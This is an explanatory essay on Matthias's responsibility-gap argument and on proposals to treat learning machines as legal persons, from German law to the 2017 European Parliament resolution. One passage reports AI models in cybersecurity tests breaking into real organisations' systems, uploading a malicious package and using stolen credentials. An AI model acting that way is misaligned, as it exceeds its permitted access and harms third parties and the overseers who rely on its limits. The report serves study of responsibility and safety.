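# Andreas Matthias's proposal to make learning machines legal persons on the model of the corporation

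## The 2004 argument that learning machines leave a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher and former programmer, argued in 2004 that machines which learn while in use can cause harm for which no human can justly be blamed. He was then working in the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany, and he later taught philosophy in Hong Kong. His German dissertation, published in 2008 as *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as Bearers of Rights"), proposed that the law make such machines legal persons, much as it does with companies. In the Daily Philosophy interview *Andreas Matthias on Writing About Philosophy*, he recalls that the lawyers he spoke to about such ideas in the early 1990s "all thought that I was nuts".

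The debate relies on three legal terms. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Human beings are legal persons, and so are limited companies. A customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf sues the company that runs the bakery, and the company pays out of its own funds. Fault liability is a duty to pay for damage that one caused by acting wrongly or carelessly. A cyclist who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message owes compensation, but one who swerves into a pedestrian because of a sudden stroke usually does not. Strict liability is a duty to pay for damage even without fault. In many countries, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor must pay the visitor's medical bills, even if the owner trained the dog well and had no reason to expect a bite.

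### From the operating manual to the gap

*The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from a familiar condition on responsibility that Matthias adapts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she controls her behaviour and its consequences. For this, she must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely to act and choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

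The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by supplying a manual, and responsibility goes with it. The manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can handle it predictably. Matthias's example is a candle, whose manual is unwritten because everybody knows how candles behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't ordinarily explode and the owner had no way to control the explosion. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, a sandstorm obscures the ground, signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society then absorbs the loss, through means such as taxes and insurance.

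Machines that change their own rules of behaviour after delivery, which Matthias calls learning automata, do not fit this scheme. No manual can list in advance what they will do, so the manufacturer lacks full control and cannot pass it to the operator.

Matthias's clearest example is a lift. In 2004, office towers already had lift controllers that analysed traffic in the building and adjusted themselves to shorten waiting times. Suppose one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The operator of the building did not command this, and the controller has altered its own parameters to suit the building since the manufacturer delivered it. There may even be a mathematical proof that the algorithm will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but that would not guarantee a particular passenger a short wait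 on a particular morning. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer could not predict or prevent the event, and so cannot justly be held responsible for it. He also considers the objection that the manufacturer can at least predict performance statistically. He answers that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, an error is still possible, and the statistic does not settle who is responsible when one occurs.

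Matthias gives three more examples. A Mars vehicle stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and later drives into a hole because it relied on this experience. An imagined advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, and injures a child while running around the apartment. A diagnostic program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images in rural areas that have no senior pathologist, and gives a healthy patient a false alarm. The cancer case fits less well with the other two. Its programmer knew that false alarms would happen and preferred them to missed cancers, so his good reason for that choice excuses him more than ignorance does. The program as described also need not keep learning once it is in the clinic.

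Matthias backs up his examples with a short history of programming, in which the programmer gives up control in stages. In conventional software she writes every statement and is responsible for finding and correcting every error. In rule-based expert systems she no longer determines the order in which the program applies its rules, but she can still read and correct them. With neural networks she can no longer do this either, because they store what they have learned as a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Their makers can only feed in test patterns and observe the output. Matthias thinks it especially important that the makers cannot see what the network has failed to learn.

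Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, goes further because it removes the line between training and use. If a week-long conference takes place on floor 34, the lifts should learn to wait there, then unlearn the habit when the guests have left. Such a system has to try things that turn out badly, so its designer must permit errors in operation that a conventional programmer would remove. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program, which puts a layer of machine-made code between the designer and the product. Autonomous agents act out of their maker's sight, so she may not hear of a fault until long after it has done its damage. As the designer's influence declines, that of the environment grows, including that of all the people the machine happens to meet.

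Matthias calls the result the responsibility gap, a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for. Society can stop using the machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with the gap. He closes by demanding that moral practice and legislation address it. The paper does not propose making machines legal persons, and Matthias compared them with corporations only later, in his dissertation.

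### Whether there is a gap

The argument is weakest in its first footnote, where Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, as one. Control may well be necessary for blame, but it is plainly not necessary for a duty to pay. A dog owner, for example, can owe damages without having had control of the dog. Marino and Tamburrini made this reply in *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006). They agree that programmers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do, and cite results from machine learning theory showing that even a system that provably comes close to its target behaviour with high probability may fail disastrously in the remaining cases. But they argue that victims can still be compensated. Courts already hold parents responsible for damage done by their children, and producers for damage done by their goods,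 on the principle that whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. This seems right, and it confines the gap to moral responsibility, though whether liability law leaves victims unpaid in practice is a separate question.

Even the moral claim is open to doubt, because somebody decided to switch the machine on. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, allowing that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this a different point, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, treats it as the main one. Its central example is a driver who knows that she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, yet few people would excuse her, because she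 knew of the risk and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, though not when or where.

The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable, so whether there is a gap depends largely on how specifically the harm is described. Hardly anyone could foresee that a robot dog would start galloping to save its battery, but anyone who buys a robot that runs around the apartment can foresee that it may collide with a child. People usually judge blame by the broader description. A driver who jumps a red light and hits a pedestrian is still to blame, even though she could not have known which pedestrian would be crossing. By that standard, the harms in most of Matthias's own examples look foreseeable.

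But the driver with epilepsy could presumably have taken a bus, while a learning system, as Matthias adds in the same footnote, may have no "safe" alternative. He also says that society as a whole accepts the cancer program's risk because it expects the benefits to be greater. A rural clinic that has no pathologist and warns its patients of false alarms knowingly takes a risk by using the program, but it is hard to see what anyone should blame the clinic for.

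Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), describes such cases in terms of answerability. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling for him to treat the death as none of his business. He must answer to the parents by explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care. Kiener's rule is that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. If software drives the lorry, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all meet this description, and the problem is then that too many people are responsible. This helps victims who want an explanation, but it leaves Matthias's claim about blame largely intact, because on Kiener's account an answerable person can avert blame by showing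 that she took due care.

So the answer varies with the kind of responsibility in question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem accordingly:

- A culpability gap opens when nobody deserves blame for a wrong, as in a road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
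- A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because a private contractor built the system behind its decisions.
- An active responsibility gap opens when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias wrote only about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies produce harm without a culprit, so learning machines did not create this gap.

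Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which appeared online in 2020, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. He says people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting the behaviour it has learned. But this changes what it means to hold something to account. Retraining the lift controller may protect the next executive, but the first one still has nobody to resent, and the controller cannot give him a reason for what it did. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar argument about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. People can judge the text these models produce by moral standards, but Keshet argues that the models do not own it as a commitment and that the random variation in their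 output is not choice. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues instead that AI systems can be blamed. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) reports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat AI systems as bearers of responsibility in the way that organisations are, which is close to Matthias's later thinking.

A more moderate form of denial is to accept that some harms will have no culprit and argue that this is no cause for alarm. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society may accept AI failures in the same way, provided that it keeps them as rare as is technically feasible and limits the risk to each person. The best reply comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who find this close to question-begging. Engineers know what reasonable care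 means for a bridge, but it is disputed whether anyone can set a comparable standard for systems whose behaviour emerges from data and from the actions of many companies and users. Their reply does not show that such a standard is impossible. If one emerges, much of the culpability gap would close, because people who fell short of it would be at fault.

### Models that no longer learn in use

Matthias's strongest premise was that the machine goes on learning after delivery. Most current AI models do not, because their developers train them before release and the weights stay fixed until the next version. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which applies his argument to chatbots that people consult for advice, lists statelessness among their technical features, meaning that they carry nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it again. A developer can test a fixed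 model for as long as it likes before selling it, but the manufacturer of a lift that adapts to each building cannot.

Other parts of the argument still apply. A language model is a neural network, and its developers still learn what it will do largely by trying it out. Many models now also work as agents, using software tools with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes their unpredictability to the mixture of instructions from developer and user, the model's own earlier output, the results of its tool calls and the behaviour of other agents. The environment still shapes each action, as Matthias said it would, but now through what the model reads rather than by rewriting its rules.

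Both of these works infer a gap from the fact that no single party has complete control, but that fact does not show that there is one. Matthias asked only for sufficient control, and hardly anyone has complete control over anything. When many people contribute to an outcome, several of them may each bear part of the responsibility. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Crew members had left the doors open or failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The blame was hard to apportion, but several people shared it.

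Four incidents at the AI company Anthropic illustrate these considerations. The company tests its Claude models by having them break into practice computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four of these tests, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July, when the company regarded them as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*,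 which also identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The misconfiguration is an ordinary human mistake, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened without it. But the mistake cannot account for all of the responsibility. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

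Some of the findings about the models' own part resemble Matthias's picture of a designer who has lost control. Audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, and a search through the training data found no single root cause. But the company had described milder forms of both faults in its published reports on earlier models, and it ran these tests without the safeguards that accompany its released products, as is usual for such tests. It knew what kind of harm to guard against, though not how severe it would be, which is roughly the position of the driver with epilepsy.

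Anthropic has since measured the risk in a simulated version of one of the tests. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30% of runs. Matthias would say that we can't use such figures to decide who is responsible for any particular break-in. A developer can still use them to judge the risk of letting the model run unsupervised, although Anthropic is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.

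## The 2008 proposal to treat learning machines like corporations

Matthias's 2004 paper left the responsibility gap to lawmakers. In his dissertation, completed at the Humboldt University of Berlin in 2007, he proposed that they make learning machines legal persons, which would pay for damage with their own money or insurance. Logos published the dissertation in 2008 as a 272-page book, *Automaten als Träger von Rechten*, with the subtitle *Plädoyer für eine Gesetzesänderung* ("a plea for a change in the law"). A second edition followed in 2010.

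### How a company holds rights and duties

A limited company owns its assets separately from the people who own the company. If the company behind a bakery has €50,000 in the bank, that money belongs to the company, not its shareholders. The customer with the broken tooth can collect from the bank account, the ovens and the delivery van. But under the rule of limited liability, she ordinarily has no claim on the shareholders' houses or savings, so they can lose only what they put into the company. The separation also protects the company from its shareholders' creditors. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's assets.

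A company cannot sign a lease itself, so the law counts certain acts of certain people as the company's own. German lawyers call these people, such as the managing directors, the company's organs. If a director signs a lease in the company's name, the company owes the rent, even after the director leaves.

### Who answers for the damage

Matthias put the argument for extending this arrangement to machines most simply in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. He compares an accident that a self-driving car's programmer could not have foreseen to an earthquake that destroys a properly constructed building. The state can treat the accident like the earthquake and hold nobody responsible, or it can look for somebody to hold responsible. If no human can justly be held responsible, perhaps the only remaining option is to hold the machine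 responsible.

He then separates civil law from criminal law. He describes civil law as dealing with compensation for economic damage, which involves money but not moral guilt. To take part, a machine only needs to act without supervision and make its own decisions. Even a chess computer does this within the limits of the board, because no programmer chooses its moves. The law could treat such a machine as responsible and have it take out insurance, paid for with part of the value it produces. Matthias calls this a fiction, one of many in law, so nobody has to claim that the machine really is a person. Likewise, when a firm causes damage, the firm pays as a legal construct, and its boss and employees do not.

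According to *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010), Matthias's book goes further into how a machine might handle money. He argues that machines already do economic work and could learn to manage a bank account, so they could earn money, pay damages out of it and sign insurance contracts. He also distinguishes three classes of person. Legal persons are the widest class and need no moral dimension. Moral persons also respond to moral reasoning and can incur guilt, and social persons are moral persons whom society fully accepts. He warns against equating persons with human beings, because societies have often refused to treat some human beings as persons.

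Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin point out in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* (2020) that the choice between treating the harm like an earthquake and holding the machine guilty leaves out strict liability. This objection is hard for Matthias to reject because, on his own account of civil law, paying damages implies no guilt, so it is not obviously unjust to make the car's operator pay.

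So the proposal needs a different defence, namely that making the machine pay would be useful. One reason comes from Koops and colleagues, who worry that owners liable for every decision of software they cannot predict may stop using it, even where it does more good than harm.

### From duties to rights

The book's title refers to rights for machines, although the problem it addresses is one of duties. A machine would need some rights to meet those duties. A car that owes compensation to a cyclist must be able to own money and keep it out of reach of its owner's creditors. To insure itself, it must be able to make a binding contract and sue an insurer that refuses to pay. To contest a false claim, it needs a court hearing and presumably somebody to speak for it there. This is an inference from how debts work, and Matthias does not spell it out in the interview. These rights fall well short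 of human rights, since owing compensation does not give a car a right to vote or to stay switched on.

Matthias does not think any of this should depend on consciousness. He told Reisener and Lehr that nobody knows what consciousness is or how it works, and that he could not even be certain his interviewers had it. People judge consciousness by signs such as speech, but these are unreliable. Phones could already talk in 2012, and nobody seriously thought chat programs were conscious, while a person who speaks no German is still conscious. Legal rules have to work in practice, so he would not base them on something so poorly understood.

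The comparison with companies supports him here, because a company can owe rent without being conscious. The argument would be much weaker for rights that protect a machine's own welfare, which would make little sense if the machine could not feel anything.

Matthias (2009) takes a similar approach in *From coder to creator*, proposing criteria for "purely legal responsibility" that are meant to avoid the mind-body problem. The chapter also mentions an alternative, information ethicist Bernd Stahl's "quasi-responsibility", which people could ascribe to computers without first deciding whether computers are persons.

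### One accident under three rules

An example with invented numbers shows what the corporate model would change. A self-driving taxi earns €60,000 a year in fares and costs €40,000 to run. The remaining €20,000 has to pay for liability insurance, which costs €4,000 and covers up to €1 million per accident. In its fourth year, the taxi hits a cyclist, causing her €1.5 million in losses. Nobody made a mistake in building, maintaining or using the taxi, and the manufacturer is not liable for a defect.

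Under fault liability, nobody owes the cyclist anything, so the liability insurer does not pay. Under strict liability, the operator owes her the full amount. The insurer pays €1 million of it and the operator must pay the other €500,000.

Under the corporate model, the taxi owes her the money. Suppose it has put €2,500 a year into its own fund, which now holds €10,000. The fund and the insurer pay what they can, and because of limited liability, the operator does not have to pay the rest.

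| Rule | Insurer pays | Operator pays | Taxi's fund pays | Cyclist's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | €0 | €0 | no fund | €1,500,000 |
| Strict liability of the operator | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | no fund | €0 |
| Corporate model | €1,000,000 | €0 | €10,000 | €490,000 |

The cyclist recovers far more under the corporate model than under fault liability, and more still under strict liability if the operator has €500,000. If the law required insurance of €1.5 million, she would recover everything under either the corporate model or strict liability.

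Nearly all of the money she receives comes from premiums paid for other cars. At €4,000 a year, this taxi's premiums would take 250 years to cover the payout for this one accident. The insurance works because many cars are insured and few have accidents this bad, which would be just as true if none of the cars were legal persons.

Personhood has two advantages over compulsory insurance alone. The taxi's fund would survive its operator's bankruptcy, and the cyclist could sue the taxi without first finding out who was behind it. The second advantage is small for a car, because the number plate leads to the keeper, but it would matter more for a trading program whose owner is hard to trace or lives abroad. However, Koops and colleagues warn that software which keeps changing its form and moves around a network may itself be hard to identify. If the law has released the owner from liability,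 the victim may then have nobody to sue.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin doubt that personhood is needed even for practical purposes. They say that a machine has no money of its own to contribute, and that the law could set up a compensation fund without calling the machine a person. Matthias could reply that the taxi earns its fares, but those belong to the operator unless the law gives them to the taxi. Either way, the €6,500 a year for insurance and the fund comes out of money the operator would otherwise have kept.

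An operator can also get limited liability under existing law. Koops and colleagues suggest that someone who fears the unpredictable acts of a software agent can set up a corporation to bear the liability. If a company leases the taxi, insures it for €1 million and has €10,000 in the bank, the cyclist will be €490,000 short, as under the corporate model. For a taxi, then, Matthias's change in the law would add little to what an operator can already achieve by setting up a company.

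### Guilt and punishment

The book asked for more than compensation. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin read it as a plea to make certain learning machines liable under criminal as well as civil law, and to do so already. Koops and colleagues take Matthias to be thinking of machines in the foreseeable future, perhaps not of existing ones. Both report that he sets five conditions for bearing legal responsibility, and Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin explain how he applies the most important of them to a chess program:

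- Intentionality. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Matthias ascribes beliefs and goals to a system if this is the simplest way to predict its behaviour correctly. People say that a chess program wants to get its king out of the line of fire because they cannot follow its calculations.
- Responsiveness to reasons. The system must register reasons for and against an action and change its plans accordingly, as the program does when it selects a move.
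- Second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Matthias likens a single move to a first-order desire and the choice between whole sequences of moves to a second-order one.
- Legal sanity. The system's second-order desires must resemble those of the others around it.
- The ability to tell the intended consequences of an action from those that are merely foreseeable.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that talk of what a chess program wants may be only a figure of speech, like saying that a thermostat "notices" that a room is warm. They add that one can understand even a very strong chess computer as a system that makes whatever moves suit the goal its makers gave it. This second point is a weaker objection than it looks, because predicting a system's moves from its goal is close to what Dennett recommends.

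Their objection about second-order desires is better. Someone who wants to get from Munich to Hamburg quickly may want a direct flight as a means of doing so, but the wish to arrive quickly is not a wish about the wish to fly. A chess strategy is related to its moves in the same way. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, from whom Matthias takes the idea of second-order desires, had in mind cases like a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants his desire to abstain to win. The chess program has nothing comparable. At best it is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a being that follows its strongest desire and does not care which desire that is.

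This is a serious problem for holding machines guilty of crimes, but it hardly affects the case of the insured taxi, because a duty to pay money does not require the debtor to evaluate its own desires.

The book's case for punishing machines is also weak. According to Koops and colleagues, Matthias argued that punishment could serve both prevention and retribution, and that retribution works if it gives the victim an adequate feeling of satisfaction, even if the machine does not perceive it as retribution. They object that he does not explain how punishing machines would prevent anything, and that theories of retribution are not about the individual victim's feelings.

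By 2012 Matthias had changed his mind. He told Reisener and Lehr that he now thought machines were unlikely to meet the high demands of criminal law and moral responsibility in the near future. He still saw a use for prevention. He said that five years in prison do not necessarily improve an offender, whereas reprogramming a machine can guarantee that a particular malfunction (the term he preferred to "crime") will not recur, although others may appear.

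This is often true of conventional software, but for neural networks it conflicts with Matthias's 2004 paper, where he stressed that a network's makers cannot read what it has learned and have to rely on tests. Retraining a network and testing it again may provide good evidence that the fault is gone, but not a guarantee.

In the same interview, Matthias questioned the idea of a moral machine. He drew on Martin Heidegger's view that a tool works only within a context of purposes. A laser printer without toner, paper or a computer is just a large, strange stone, while human beings can set their own purposes. Matthias said that if we take this distinction seriously, trying to raise machines to human status may be both misguided and incredibly dangerous, because it suggests that people are nothing more than machines.

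In the interview, Matthias therefore narrows the book's thesis by dropping the idea of criminal guilt for machines for the foreseeable future, while keeping the idea of an insured machine that pays damages. The warning about reducing people to machines also conflicts with an argument in the book. According to Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, Matthias concedes there that a machine's intentions only reflect those of its makers, but replies that human intentions are second-hand too, because people are "survival machines" that evolution has shaped to preserve their genes. He can drop this argument and keep the corporate model, since a company needs no intentions beyond those of the people who run it.

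## How lawyers developed the idea up to the European Parliament's resolution of 2017

The idea of giving machines a legal status is older than Matthias's proposal. In 1989, Lothar Philipps asked whether there could be law for a people of artificial beings. In 2004, the year of Matthias's paper on the responsibility gap, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner published a legal analysis of human and electronic agents. Two years later, the legal theorist Gunther Teubner wrote about software agents and great apes as possible new actors in law and politics. After Matthias's book, Malte-Christian Gruber wrote on the subject in 2012, and Jan-Erik Schirmer and Jan-Philipp Günther did so in 2016. In a footnote to the Tübingen law dissertation *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Hawighorst (2026) lists all of these authors except Philipps as early examples of the view that AI systems should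 have a legal status.

### What lawyers took from Matthias

Few writers engaged directly with the book. Koops and his co-authors discussed it in 2010, and Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin examined its criteria closely in 2020, though theirs is a work of philosophy. Other writers on the subject cite the book in passing or not at all. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues survey the German debate on legal personality for machines and name Teubner, Gruber, Philipps and Schirmer, but not Matthias.

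The closest parallel to Matthias's criteria is in a chapter by Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (Gless and Seelmann 2016). They set undemanding conditions for personhood and expect machines to meet them before long. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin note that the chapter's treatment of a program that plays Go is very similar to what Matthias says about chess programs. In the same volume, Gerhard Seher rejects criminal responsibility for machines for the foreseeable future. He argues that a machine cannot respond to a legal norm as a norm, so it does not act in the sense that criminal law requires, and that it cannot be guilty because it has no free will.

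The term "responsibility gap" was more successful than the proposal. Hawighorst treats the gap as the main subject of the legal debate, but divides it into problems that have little to do with blame. One is how a machine can make a contract. German law requires a declaration of intent, which normally comes from a human being, but a program that trades shares may determine without human input when to buy and how many. Forster and Rieder (2021) point out in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that the program is not a messenger either, because it produces the declaration itself instead of delivering somebody else's.

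Another problem arises when one party to a contract causes damage to the other. Wendehorst (2020), in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?*, gives the example of a bank that checks whether a customer is creditworthy. If an employee gets this wrong, the bank is liable even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the bank uses software from a reputable supplier, follows the instructions and monitors it properly, the prevailing view is that it is not liable. This leaves a gap for the customer, who may not care whether anyone deserves blame. Wendehorst would close it by applying the rule for employees to highly autonomous software, and this does not require making the software a legal person.

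### Partial legal capacity

Some German lawyers looked for a status between thing and person. They could build on the idea of partial legal capacity, the ability to hold only the rights and duties that a particular function requires. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, gives examples from existing law. An unborn child can inherit and is protected against injury, although it cannot yet hold rights generally. The courts have also recognised partial capacity for associations of flat owners. Legal capacity therefore comes in degrees, and Gruber sees no reason to limit it to human beings and groups of human beings.

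His argument for extending it to software starts from a 2009 German court case. A woman had used her husband's eBay account to offer a necklace as "Cartier style", and the rights holders objected. The husband had kept his login details in a desk she had access to. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that someone who fails to protect such details must be treated as if he had acted himself. In Gruber's reading, the court had in effect made the account a part of the husband. He warns that if courts treat increasingly independent software the same way, they will hold people to duties of care that nobody can fulfil.

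The case supports this only up to a point, since the husband could have locked the drawer. Gruber himself, in *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* (2013), also describes an older way the law makes people pay for what they cannot control. In the early days of the railways, fault liability often left injured passengers and workers with nothing, because nobody could fully control steam power. Lawmakers responded by making railway operators strictly liable, and later introduced similar rules for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. In return they usually capped damages, which made it easier to require insurance. With such a cap, the cyclist hit by the self-driving taxi in the earlier example might not recover her full €1.5 million under strict liability either.

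Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposes partial legal capacity as a "halfway" status for machines because he thinks the debate has focused too much on full personality. His 2016 article treated the robot as a representative, like a shop assistant who sells goods in the shop owner's name. The contract then binds the owner, and the assistant needs no money of her own.

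This works less well when a representative goes beyond her authority. Under German law she may then have to pay the other party herself. Forster and Rieder point out that a robot has nothing to pay with, and that the limits of its authority are hard to set if it decides for itself what to do. Representation also covers only legal dealings. A taxi that runs into a cyclist is not making a declaration on anyone's behalf, so lawmakers would still have to decide who pays for the accident.

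### Beck's electronic person

Of the German designs, the closest to the corporate model is the legal scholar Susanne Beck's, which gives the robot its own money. When she worked it out, she already doubted whether lawyers should ask about a robot's status at all. She compares the question with older disputes about animals and embryos in *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen*, a talk that she developed into a chapter published in 2013. Settling a status helps lawyers because they can then draw analogies and apply existing rules to a new case instead of arguing every point afresh.

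An analogy can lead lawyers to notice only the similarities, or only the differences. They might compare a robot to a tool, a messenger, a representative, an animal, a company or a human being, but the rules for each of these fit a robot only partly. Beck adds that science fiction has distorted people's intuitions about robots, and that concepts such as action, autonomy and dignity do not transfer easily from people to machines.

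The alternative is to write separate rules for separate problems, with no general status. Such rules can be more precise, but Beck expects them to become complicated and to lack a consistent overall idea. As a compromise, she proposes that lawmakers create a status without claiming that it reflects the nature of the machine. She would have them use neutral legal concepts such as liability where possible, and human ones such as guilt only when necessary.

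This is a better foundation than the one in Matthias's book, where he tried to show that a chess program has intentions and second-order desires. Beck's electronic person would need neither, so critics of those criteria would have to find a different objection to her design, for example that it is unnecessary.

The design has four main parts:

- A pool of assets, paid for by the programmer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user. The machine might also add to it through a kind of wage.
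- A public register with details of each machine, comparable to the commercial register in which German companies appear.
- Liability of the machine itself, within the area in which it takes part in legal dealings, together with the rights it needs there.
- Recourse to the human beings involved if somebody can prove that one of them made a mistake.

The last part matters most for victims. If the taxi's operator had ignored a warning about a faulty sensor, the cyclist could claim from the operator as well as the pool. In the original example nobody made a mistake, so she could claim only from the pool, and her compensation would depend on how much the contributors had paid in. Beck's outline does not set an amount.

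The register would help a victim find the right pool, but Forster and Rieder report two doubts about such schemes. A register may not help if nobody can locate the AI system that caused the damage, and a liability fund can run out of money.

### The route through company law

Beck's design would need new legislation. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued from 2014 that American law might already allow software to run a company with no human owner. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form whose owners, known as members, set its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

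1. One person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She enters into an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement provides that the company will do whatever a particular software system determines.
4. She transfers any equipment that the system needs to the company.
5. She withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

Under this arrangement the company is the legal person, not the software, and the operating agreement makes the software's decisions count as the company's acts. Bayern and his co-authors imagine an online storage service that takes payments from customers, rents space from larger providers and runs entirely by algorithm. Nobody would have to settle whether the software has intentions, because only the company's papers would matter legally.

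The fifth step is the doubtful one, since Bayern and colleagues concede that state laws often do not permit or foresee a company of this kind. New York's statute, for example, allows an LLC to remain without members for 180 days or for another period set in its operating agreement.

German law is stricter. Its limited company, the GmbH, needs at least one member when it is formed, but can lose its last member later, for instance by inheriting that member's shares. Lawyers have argued about such ownerless companies since 1915, and most now think these companies can exist only for a transitional period before being dissolved. One objection is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and his co-authors reply that this objection is much weaker if software can make them.

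Wendehorst's idea of an "e-GmbH" is more limited. She rejects the electronic person, partly because treating machines like humans even in a few respects would encourage ethically dubious confusion. But if a machine had to have its own assets, she says, a new form of company would be the more obvious way to provide them. Forster and Rieder treat this as a proposal, although Wendehorst expects strict liability and compulsory insurance to achieve the desired results more easily.

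Forster and Rieder call the e-GmbH an artificial detour. It puts a company in between instead of attaching liability directly to the robot, and this adds the problems of company law to those of robots. They prefer a third category of person, beside human beings and organisations, with only the rights and duties that dealings with robots require. They see no need for full legal capacity, which would raise questions such as whether a robot may marry.

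Using company law to give AI systems legal status may not be much more roundabout than creating a new legal category for them. To design a legal status for AI systems, Hawighorst has to consider when it begins and ends, how to identify its holder, who represents the holder and what assets the holder needs. Company law already answers these questions for companies. A new category would need its own answers, but lawmakers would probably borrow many of them from company law.

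The designs differ from Matthias's corporate model mainly in who supplies the money and how far human beings stay liable:

| Design | Where the money comes from | Who acts | When humans remain liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate model (Matthias) | The machine's earnings and insurance | The machine | Not for harm they could not control |
| Electronic person (Beck) | A pool paid for by those who make, sell and use the machine, perhaps with a wage | The machine | When somebody can prove their mistake |
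| Partial legal capacity (Schirmer) | The person the machine represents | The machine, in that person's name | For contracts within the machine's authority |
| Memberless LLC (Bayern) | The founder's contribution and the company's income | The company, as the software determines | No member is left to hold liable |
| E-GmbH (Wendehorst) | The company's own assets | Left open | Left open |

### The resolution of 16 February 2017

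The idea reached European politics on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission on civil law rules for robotics. The Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. This definition is broader than Matthias's concept of a learning automaton, because a machine can meet it without changing its own rules.

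In paragraph 59, the Parliament asked the Commission to consider the implications of all possible legal solutions when assessing the impact of a future law. One solution, listed at point (f), was to create a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", so that "at least the ..." could become electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

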